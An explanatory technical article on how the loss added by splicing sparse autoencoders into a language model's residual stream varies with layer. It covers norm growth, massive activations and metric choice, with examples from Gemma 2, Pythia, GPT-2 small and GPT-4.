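# How the loss from splicing in residual-stream sparse autoencoders varies with layer

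## Sparse autoencoders, splicing and the loss it adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal activations as sums of a few learned directions. Each activation is a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, train SAEs because the learned directions often mean something to a person, while the individual numbers rarely do. To test how much the approximation error matters to the model, researchers splice in the SAE, replacing the true activation with the approximation as the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The damage depends on the layer where they splice it in.

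### Loss, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

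A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of 4.61 nats. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Evaluations average the loss over many thousands of tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks, called layers, that share the same design. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward sublayer, usually called the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately.

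Neither sublayer overwrites what it reads. Each adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole stack, one such vector per token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Let *t* be the token's embedding, the vector with which the stream begins, and let *a* and *m* be the outputs of attention and the MLP. Counting layers from zero, the stream after layer *l* is a running sum:

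$$x_l = t + \sum_{i=0}^{l} (a_i + m_i)$$

After the last layer, the model turns this sum into one score per vocabulary entry and the scores into probabilities.

A sublayer does not read the stream raw. It first normalizes the vector to a standard size. Gemma 2 and Llama use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its *d* entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale *g*:

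$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Under RMSNorm, doubling the length of the residual stream without changing its direction leaves the next sublayer's input unchanged. GPT-2 and Pythia use layer norm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries first. The residual stream is not normalized between layers, and its length, the residual norm, usually grows with depth, which makes errors harder to compare between layers. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a further RMSNorm on the output of each sublayer, before that output is added to the stream.

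### The autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list *f* of non-negative numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of *f* belongs to one latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is that latent's direction. The reconstruction is therefore a constant vector plus a weighted sum of these directions. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is much larger than the number of entries in *x*. For example, a typical small SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. The activation function σ sets most latents to zero on any token. L0 is the average number of latents that stay active.

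Training minimizes the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction while keeping L0 low. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses ReLU SAEs, which set negative values to zero and are trained with a penalty proportional to the L1 norm, the sum of all latent activations. A heavier penalty gives a lower L0. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trains TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. These keep the *k* largest latents and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at *k*. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU SAEs, which set every latent below its own learned threshold to zero. Their training penalizes the number of active latents directly but doesn't fix it, so it can vary from token to token.

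The choice of design affects fidelity as well as sparsity. An L1 penalty penalizes the size of the active latents as well as their number, so it shrinks them all towards zero and makes the reconstruction too weak. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that, with any of these designs, lowering L0 at a fixed width typically reduces reconstruction accuracy.

### The splicing test

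The test needs a trained SAE and some text that the SAE did not see in training. For a splice after layer *l*, the steps are these:

1. Run the unmodified model on the text and record its average loss.
2. Run it again up to the end of layer *l* and capture the residual stream at each token.
3. Encode and decode each captured vector with the SAE.
4. Put the reconstructions back in place of the originals and run the remaining layers on them, with all the model's weights unchanged.
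5. Record the average loss of the resulting predictions and compare it with the loss from step 1.

Many evaluations also include a zero-ablation run, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes all three runs and averages them over 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens for its SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Language models predict better with more context, so the normal loss differs between two such set-ups, and the loss added by splicing may differ too. Comparisons between layers are cleanest when the text and sequence length stay the same.

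### What the runs measure

Let L with the subscripts clean, SAE and zero stand for the average losses of the three runs. Delta loss is the plain difference:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{clean}}$$

Lieberum and colleagues use the added loss as their main measure of fidelity, and Gao and colleagues report it as "delta cross-entropy". Delisle and Tan (2026) call it "splice cost" in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

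Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. A splice that happens to raise this probability at one position can cancel the harm at another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole predicted distributions instead. With *p* the normal model's probabilities and *q* the spliced model's, it is, at each position,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

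where *v* runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the tokens of the text were random draws from *p*, the expected delta loss would equal the expected KL divergence exactly, so for a model that predicts well the two figures tend to lie close together.

Two other measures look only at the activation and leave the rest of the model out. Relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) sets the squared error against that of a crude guess, the mean activation x̄, repeated for every token:

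$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|}{\|x\|}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean activation. A few very large activations can make FVU misleading. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where nearly all the variance lies along one direction. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

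Loss recovered puts the spliced model on a scale between zero ablation and the unmodified model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% on this measure and a perfect one scores 100%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE benchmarks, also includes it. The measure is a weak guide to differences between layers because its denominator depends on how much zero ablation raises the model's loss.

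None of these measures tests whether the latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE, because an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

### An example: layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the stream after layer 12, counting from zero, is the exact midpoint of the stack. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, publishes test results for a Gemma Scope SAE at this point, a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the model's normal loss is 2.94 nats. With the SAE spliced in, it is 3.05, and with the activation set to zero, 12.44. Hence

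$$\Delta L = 3.05 - 2.94 = 0.11 \text{ nats}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.99$$

Because loss is a negative log probability, an increase of 0.11 multiplies the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token by exp(−0.11), or about 0.90, lowering it from 5.3% to 4.7%. The effect on single tokens can be much larger or smaller. The KL divergence on the same page is 0.10 nats, close to the delta loss.

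The ablated loss of 12.44 is about what a model would get by guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Gemma 2's sublayers have no constant terms, so if the residual stream is set to zero at every token, it stays zero through the remaining layers. Every one of the roughly 256,000 vocabulary entries then gets the same probability, which gives a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. Neuronpedia also lists an ablated loss of 12.44 for a splice at layer 9 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, which has the same vocabulary. A loss recovered of 0.99 at layer 12 therefore shows only that the spliced model does far better than uniform guessing.

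The reconstruction is much less accurate than a delta loss of 0.11 might suggest. The SAE explains 75% of the variance, an FVU of 0.25. The average activation has a length of 149, the average reconstruction has a length of 138, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.92. These figures imply that the splice adds an error vector about 0.39 times as long as the original activation. The square of 0.39 is only 0.15, less than the FVU, because FVU divides the squared error by the variance around the mean activation rather than by the full squared length. The reconstruction is shorter than the original by about the same factor as the cosine, 0.92, as expected if the SAE leaves out part of the vector and gets the size of the rest about right.

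### Nothing gets around the splice

A splice in the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far for a token. The stream after layer *l* contains the embedding and the output of every sublayer up to that point, and the later layers have no other record of them. Attention offers no way round: it does let a later layer read other tokens, but only through those tokens' own streams at the same depth, and the splice has replaced those as well. If *e* is the reconstruction minus the original, the rest of the model runs on

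$$\hat{x}_l = t + \sum_{i=0}^{l}(a_i + m_i) + e$$

and has no means of telling *e* apart from the true sum, except in so far as *e* looks unlike anything the model normally produces.

Splicing in an SAE on a single MLP's output is much less disruptive, because its error affects only one term of the sum and the embedding and all the other terms bypass the SAE. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found a consistently higher delta loss for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although FVU was roughly comparable at all three sites. They conjecture that even small errors in the residual stream can noticeably harm the model's performance, whereas one sublayer's output is usually a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that output is small relative to the stream.

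A model's depth profile is a plot of delta loss against the layer of the splice, with sparsity and width held equal. It is not obvious in advance whether the curve should rise or fall with depth. An early splice corrupts a vector that holds little beyond the token itself, but the error then passes through almost the whole model. After a late splice, few layers remain that the error could disturb or that could correct it, and the replaced vector holds the results of nearly all the model's computation.

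Published SAEs do not have equal sparsity across layers by default. For Gemma 2 2B, the layer 2 SAE on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-res-16k* has the same width as the layer 12 SAE but an average L0 of 141, against about 80. The layer 16 SAE on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 16-gemmascope-res-16k* has an average L0 of 78. In a direct comparison, the layer 2 SAE would have about sixty more active latents per token to reconstruct the activation, and part of any advantage it showed would come from those. With TopK SAEs, researchers can match sparsity by using the same *k* at every layer. With ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, they train several at each layer under different sparsity penalties, plot delta loss against L0, and compare the layers' curves at the same L0.

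## How residual norm growth distorts comparisons between layers

SAEs trained with identical settings at different layers often end up with different sparsity, partly because the activations differ in size. In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the residual norm grows roughly exponentially with depth. It rises by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Any measure of SAE quality that depends on activation size will therefore also change with depth, even if the SAEs at all layers are equally good.

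### Why the norm grows

Some growth follows from the arithmetic of adding vectors. If a sublayer adds an output *u* to the stream *x*, the new squared length is

$$\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u$$

An output at right angles to the stream increases the stream's norm, and only an output that points against the stream can reduce it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that in a high-dimensional space, successive outputs are unlikely to point against the stream consistently enough to offset the growth. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that prevents this growth.

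In GPT-2 XL, the residual norm grows by a factor of 1.045³⁰, or about 3.7, between layer 10 and layer 40. If all layer outputs had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the norm would grow as the square root of the number of layers and would only double. It grows faster because later outputs are longer and point partly in the direction of the stream. Without that alignment, outputs of the observed length would produce much less growth.

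Layer norm is a likely reason for the growth, because it removes the stream's length from each sublayer's input. To erase an old component, a sublayer would have to write its negative at exactly the right scale. Writing new information slightly larger than the old is easier, and the old information then shrinks as a share of the stream. The weights of GPT-2 XL partly fit this explanation. The attention weights that determine what a head writes grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produce exponentially growing outputs even on random normalized inputs, although these outputs are much longer than those from real text.

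*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar explanation using a simple model. Suppose that *L* layers have each added an independent vector of length 1 to the stream. The stream then has an expected squared length of *L*, so the next layer needs an output of length about √*L* to overwrite it. Because training penalizes large weights, the paper attributes the larger outputs mainly to the learned scales in the normalization step at each sublayer's input.

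The 4.5% rate does not apply to other models. In GPT-2 small the norm grows faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models it falls at some depths. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten grade-school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B. The norm grew rapidly, while the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's contribution stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. In the first half, most layers' outputs pointed partly against the stream, while in the second half they tended to reinforce it. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, but in the Qwen 3 models the later layers' contributions declined less.

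Designers of new models now often restrain the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls it a well-known property of pre-norm transformers, which normalize each sublayer's input but not the stream itself, and lists several remedies. One of them, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer *l* by 1/√(*l*+1). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct fix, which divides the running sum by the square root of the number of outputs in it. With *h* for the sublayer outputs, the stream after *n* of them is

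$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,h_n$$

If the outputs are orthogonal and equal in size, the norm stays constant with depth. The SAEs in this report come from older models without such a correction. Gemma 2 normalizes its sublayer outputs, but they still accumulate in the residual stream.

### Massive activations and first tokens

A few tokens have norms far above the average for their layer. These tokens carry massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied these values in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early sublayers write them, and they stay in the stream almost unchanged because the middle sublayers typically write values two to three orders of magnitude smaller into the same entries. Near the end of the model, one or more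 sublayers cancel them by writing matching values of the opposite sign.

The start and end of this plateau differ between models. Qwen3 8B has 72 sublayers, counting attention and MLP separately. Massive activations appear at the 14th and disappear at the 70th and 72nd. In Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, only the last of the 64 sublayers removes them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the MLP of one layer and finds that activations in affected tokens can be hundreds or thousands of times those in other tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single entry of that MLP's input controls whether a token develops massive activations.

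Massive activations appear most reliably on the first token of a text. Sun and colleagues tried every token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, and 99.77% of them developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. This moves its vector towards the direction that triggers the MLP to produce them. Periods and newlines sometimes develop massive activations in the same way. Once these activations appear, the normalized vectors of all these tokens are nearly identical, so an SAE can reconstruct them very easily.

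These tokens can dominate an average. In a text of 1,024 tokens where the first has a norm of 100 and the rest have a norm of 1, with a mean near zero, the first token contributes about 91% of the total variance. If an SAE reconstructs that token perfectly but leaves 30% of the variance of the other tokens unexplained, the FVU over the whole text is 2.8%. With texts of 128 tokens, the FVU would be 0.4%, because the first token makes up a larger share of each text. Since massive activations appear only between the sublayer that writes them and the one that cancels them, a plot of FVU against depth could show a sudden improvement in the middle layers even if the reconstruction of ordinary tokens did not improve.

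The size of the effect depends on architecture. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and the largest activation in the standard pre-norm design reached 3,818. Adding a normalization step at the output of each sublayer reduced this to 520 and slightly improved predictions. Gemma 2 has such a step, so its massive activations may be smaller than Llama's. Lieberum and colleagues nevertheless excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens when they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on the base models. For the instruction-tuned model, they also left out the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

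Token position affects SAE performance even without the special tokens. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of residual-stream SAEs starts close to zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens and then levels off gradually. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, but it also seemed slightly lower at the first few positions. Short test sequences may therefore make an SAE look somewhat better than long ones do.

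### Raw error, sparsity penalties and the mean activation

The simplest distortion affects raw squared error. If two SAEs have the same relative error, their squared errors are proportional to the squared norms of their activations. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, the squared norm at layer 40 is 1.045⁶⁰, or about 14, times that at layer 10, and so is the raw squared error of an equally accurate SAE.

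Growth also changes which SAE the training produces. Suppose that the activations at one layer are *c* times as long as those at another but otherwise identical. With decoder directions of fixed length, the latents and the error *e* both scale by *c*, so the training loss with an L1 penalty of strength α becomes

$$c^2\|e\|^2 + \alpha\,c\,\|f\|_1 = c^2\left(\|e\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{c}\,\|f\|_1\right)$$

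The factor *c*² in front does not affect which SAE minimizes the loss, so the SAE for the larger activations is in effect trained with a penalty of α/*c*. Between layers 10 and 40 of GPT-2 XL, *c* is 3.7, which reduces the penalty to 27% of its original strength. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU SAEs, weakens even faster because that number does not grow with *c*. Its effective strength falls by a factor of *c*², to about a fourteenth. TopK SAEs avoid this problem because their L0 is fixed.

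The drift shows up in published SAEs. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* presents twelve ReLU SAEs, all trained with an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. Their L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, then falls to 54 and 59 at the last two layers. According to the post, the fixed coefficient meant weaker pressure toward sparsity in later layers. Explained variance fell from 99% at layer 0 to 92% at layer 9 even though more latents were active, so a comparison at equal L0 would probably show a steeper decline.

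Norm growth explains only part of the drift. *normalizing sparse autoencoders* derives the same weakening of the L1 penalty and tests a remedy on all layers of GPT-2. In ordinary SAEs, L0 tended to rise with the layer's mean norm, although the linear fit was poor. The remedy, a modified SAE that bounds the latents and scales the penalty with the squared mean norm, removed this correlation. L0 still rose and then fell with depth, so some layers do seem to need more active latents than others.

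The third distortion comes from the mean activation. Where FVU divides by the variance around the mean, some evaluations divide by the full squared length, which gives the SAE credit for reproducing a constant vector. Let the average squared length be 100, of which the mean activation accounts for 90, and let the squared error be 3. Then

$$\text{uncentred explained variance} = 1 - \frac{3}{100} = 97\%, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{3}{100-90} = 30\%$$

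If *m* is the mean activation's share of the average squared length, the uncentred unexplained share equals FVU × (1 − *m*), and the uncentred score is one minus that. If *m* is 90% at one layer and 50% at another, two SAEs with the same FVU of 30% would score 97% and 85%, although they capture the same share of the variance. At the first layer, guessing the mean every time, with no latents, would score 90%.

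In real models *m* can be substantial. The Gemma 2 2B SAE at layer 12 from the earlier example has an FVU of 0.25 and a squared relative error of about 0.15, so the mean activation makes up roughly two fifths of the average squared length. Relative error has the same weakness as uncentred explained variance, because both divide by the full length of the activation.

### How the published suites normalize activations

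Before training the Gemma Scope SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at each site by a fixed number, chosen so that the mean squared norm is 1. They do this because raw norms vary by multiple orders of magnitude across layers and sites, so a sparsity coefficient tuned at one site would otherwise not transfer to another. After training, they fold the number into the SAE's weights so that the SAE takes in and returns vectors of the original size. Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, also uses one scalar per site.

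Scaling a layer's activations by a single scalar doesn't equalize the norms of its tokens. At the same relative error, a token with ten times the typical norm contributes a hundred times the typical squared error, so training concentrates on the tokens with the largest norms unless those tokens are excluded. The scalar also doesn't remove the mean activation, which shrinks in the same proportion as everything else.

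The two suites also measure reconstruction accuracy differently. Gemma Scope's FVU is centred on the mean activation, while Llama Scope's explained variance is uncentred. A Llama Scope SAE with 97% explained variance could therefore have a centred FVU of 3% or 30%, depending on the size of the mean activation at that layer.

For OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, Gao and colleagues scale each token's vector separately. They subtract the average of the vector's entries and then scale it to length 1 before passing it to the SAE and computing reconstruction errors. Norm growth therefore doesn't affect the error, and a first token with a massive norm has the same weight as any other token, 1/64 in their 64-token texts. Unlike the centring in FVU, theirs removes only one number per token and can leave a large dataset mean in place. They still report errors using the same denominator as FVU.

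A reconstruction of length 1 would be unsuitable for splicing. Layer norm would rescale it, so the next sublayer would receive nearly the right input, but the sublayer's output would be of ordinary size and therefore far larger than the stream it was added to. The released code avoids this by restoring each token's original average and scale. In the usage example in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, the code repository for the GPT-2 small SAEs, the encoder returns the latents and a record named "info". The decoder takes both, and the example compares its output directly with the raw activation.

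OpenAI's method records two exact numbers per token that bypass the latents. A Gemma Scope SAE has to represent each token's norm through its latents and may get it wrong, so comparing delta loss between the two suites slightly favours OpenAI's method. The example code also divides each token's squared error by the squared norm of its raw activation, so its score is uncentred and not comparable with the errors in the paper.

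### Rising explained variance and worsening loss in Pythia

A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, shows how far explained variance and spliced loss can diverge. It covers Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. The main experiment trained 36 TopK SAEs, one for each of six values of *k* from 8 to 256 at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and trained on 10 million tokens. The tests used 200 held-out sequences of 256 tokens.

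The log reports reconstruction as R², which equals 1 − FVU. It reports the effect on the model as 2 minus the ratio of spliced loss to normal loss, which is 1 for a perfect splice and 0 if the loss doubles. This score is not the same as loss recovered.

At the middle layer with *k* = 8, R² was 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one, but splicing multiplied the loss by 1.66 in the smaller model and by 1.77 in the larger. The larger model had both the higher R² and the greater proportional rise in loss at all six values of *k*. The gap in R² shrank from 0.154 at *k* = 8 to 0.017 at *k* = 256. The gap in the loss score fell from 0.106 at *k* = 8 to 0.017 at *k* = 32, then widened slightly to 0.037.

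A supplementary run of 12 SAEs at middle layers added a model with 160 million parameters. With *k* = 8 it gave these results:

| Pythia model | R² | Cosine similarity | Relative error | Spliced loss ÷ normal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 1.63 |
| 160M | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 1.67 |
| 410M | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 1.73 |

R² improves steadily down the table while the loss gets worse. Cosine similarity and relative error correctly place the largest model last, but they rank the 160M model ahead of the 70M model, while the loss ranks them the other way round. At *k* = 32 and above, the three losses no longer follow the order of model size.

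The denominator of R², the variance, explains most of the discrepancy. In the main experiment at *k* = 8, the squared error per token was 43.7 in the smaller model and 161.3 in the larger, nearly four times as much. The variance per token was 226.7 in the smaller model and 4,131 in the larger, about 18 times as much. Because R² depends on the ratio of error to variance, it was higher in the larger model even though the error was also larger.

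The log's figures also suggest that the extra variance comes from tokens with very large norms. In the 410M model, the squared error is 3.9% of the variance, and so at most 3.9% of the average squared norm. If every token had the same relative error, that error would be at most about 0.20, but the average over tokens was 0.576. Both figures can hold only if tokens with very large norms supply most of the variance and have much smaller relative errors than typical tokens. Massive first-token activations would fit, though the log includes no test for them.

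The log compares models of different sizes at roughly matched depths, but the same problem can arise between layers of one model. The participation ratio estimates how many directions share the variance, and is 1 when all of it lies along a single direction. In the log, the ratio for the 410M model is 112 at layer 4, 2.0 at layer 5 and 1.2 at layer 12. R² therefore measures reconstruction along many directions at layer 4, but almost entirely along one at layer 12. The mismatch between R² and loss did not appear at the early layers. The late layers are a poor comparison between models because the smaller model's late layer is its last and the larger model's is not.

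Longer training removed part of the effect. With ten times as many training tokens at the middle layer and *k* = 32, the loss ratio fell from 1.27 to 1.10 in the smaller model and from 1.29 to 1.08 in the larger, so the larger model now did better. The share of latents that ever activated on the test text rose from 62% to 95% in the smaller model and from 50% to 94% in the larger. The short training had evidently left the bigger SAE less fully trained. At *k* = 8, where the original gap was widest, only the smaller model's SAE was retrained, on 50 million tokens. Its loss ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.33, but without retraining the larger model's SAE too, it is unclear whether the gap would remain.

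The log also covers only one SAE per setting, so it gives no estimate of how much a result would vary between training runs. The 95% intervals for the middle-layer scores in the three-model run overlap at every *k*. The evidence that splicing degrades larger models more is therefore weak. The 18-fold difference in variance is much stronger evidence that R² can mislead.

### Delta loss and the zero-ablation baseline

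Delta loss doesn't use these denominators. It subtracts the normal loss, which is the same for every layer on fixed text. A large activation norm, a large mean or a massive first-token activation can affect delta loss only by changing what the SAE learns or what the later layers do with the reconstruction. The Pythia log's ratio of spliced to normal loss shares this advantage within a single model, because it divides by the same number at every layer. It loses the advantage between models, because a better model has a lower normal loss and so a smaller denominator.

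Loss recovered is normalized by the loss that zero ablation adds, which can depend on the layer. GPT-2 and Pythia have bias terms in their sublayers, so the layers after the ablation still write to the zeroed stream, and the number of these layers depends on where the ablation is made. Suppose splicing adds 0.2 nats at each of two layers, while zero ablation adds 5 nats at the first and 10 at the second. Loss recovered is then 96% at the first layer and 98% at the second, even though the SAEs do equal harm.

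The equations that Sun and colleagues give for the Llama architecture contain no constant terms, so zeroing every token's activation at any layer yields a uniform guess, as in Gemma 2. For Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 entries, the resulting loss is 11.76 nats. The denominator of loss recovered is then the same at all layers, so the metric ranks them as delta loss does. But the denominator is so large that an extra 0.1 nats lowers loss recovered by only about one percentage point. If an evaluation leaves the first token's activation intact, the other tokens can attend to it and pick up non-zero values, and the ablated loss can again vary with depth.

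Gao and colleagues reject the zero baseline for residual-stream SAEs because even a poor reconstruction can score highly against it. Their largest GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, even though splicing it in seriously harmed the model's predictions.

### Conditions for a fair depth profile

Delta loss still depends on how each SAE was trained and tested, so a fair comparison between layers has to hold more than the metric constant, most importantly L0. A commenter on *normalizing sparse autoencoders* warns that a twofold difference in L0 makes a "pretty huge difference" to reconstruction. In the GPT-2 small SAEs trained with a fixed L1 coefficient, L0 differs almost sixfold between layers.

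Width and training tokens should match as well. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, most wider ones on 8 billion, and those with about a million latents on 16 billion, so a profile that mixes widths also mixes training lengths. Even with equal token counts, training may not have progressed equally far at every layer. In the GPT-2 small suite, about 80% of latents in the layer 0 SAE are ever active, compared with 100% from layer 6 onwards, so the early SAEs are effectively narrower than their nominal width. Reporting the share of live latents shows such differences.

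Delta loss depends on the type of test text as well as its length. Lieberum and colleagues found that it was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a collection of multilingual parliamentary proceedings. If two layers are tested on different types of text, the resulting difference in loss could easily look like an effect of depth.

Experimenters need to decide separately whether the SAE trains on first tokens, whether the splice replaces them, and whether their errors count in the averages. Leaving them out of the averages is not enough if the splice still replaces them, because many attention heads attend heavily to the first token, and a bad reconstruction there can harm predictions throughout the text. An SAE that never trained on massive activations is likely to reconstruct them badly, which would raise the loss at the layers where those activations are present.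 Leaving the first token's activation unchanged at every layer keeps this effect out of the loss profile across layers.

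## Measurements on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

OpenAI's published SAE results for GPT-4 come from a single depth, five sixths of the way through the model, so they give the loss from splicing in an SAE only at that depth. OpenAI's layer-by-layer measurements come from GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Joseph Bloom's public SAEs for the same model provide a second set of layer-by-layer measurements.

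### One depth in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues picked a point near the end of GPT-4 because they expected the residual stream there to contain many features without yet being specialized for next-token prediction. They used the same relative depth in a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture, so their comparisons between model sizes don't show how the loss varies with depth either.

The researchers trained their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, but lacked the compute to train it to convergence. Only 7% of its latents were dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million tokens. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, so splicing it in raises the loss by 1.8% as much as zero ablation does. In the Gemma 2 2B example, zero ablation added 9.5 nats. If it adds about as much in GPT-4, the splice adds roughly 0.17 nats.

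Because the zero baseline makes SAEs look better than they are, Gao and colleagues convert the loss into training compute. They estimate that training a language model as good as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes this as a roughly tenfold reduction.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a tenfold cut in compute would raise a loss of 2 nats by 12%, or 0.24 nats. This is close to the estimate from zero ablation, but both estimates use assumed values rather than GPT-4's actual losses.

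More latents would help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the FVU of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of width and *k*. One term in it does not depend on width, and so sets a floor:

$$\text{FVU floor} = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The floor is 0.20 at *k* = 32 and 0.18 at *k* = 128. If the fit holds, adding latents without limit would still leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained at these sparsities. The researchers suspect that part of the activation is unstructured noise, which an SAE is unlikely to model well. OpenAI still thinks that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. The fit uses data from one depth, so the floor could differ at other depths in GPT-4.

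### OpenAI's layer sweep on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with the same sparsity (*k* = 32) and width (32,768 latents) at every layer. The best learning rate varied with layer, but by less than a factor of two.

Normalized error was lowest in the early layers and rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. Norm growth can't explain the rise, because OpenAI scales every token's vector to length 1 before measuring the error. Delta loss and KL divergence got worse with every layer, even in the last two, where the SAEs reconstructed the stream better.

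The researchers also trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. The error on these outputs peaked around layer 6, and for attention it dropped sharply in the final layer. For several layers after the peak, the residual stream kept getting harder to reconstruct even though the sublayer outputs added to it were getting easier to reconstruct.

Gao and colleagues found no clear relation between normalized error and delta loss across layers. Within a single layer, the two were closely related, and delta loss followed a power law in the error when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width. TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than ReLU SAEs with the same error. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between SAEs of the same type at the same layer, but a poor one for comparing layers.

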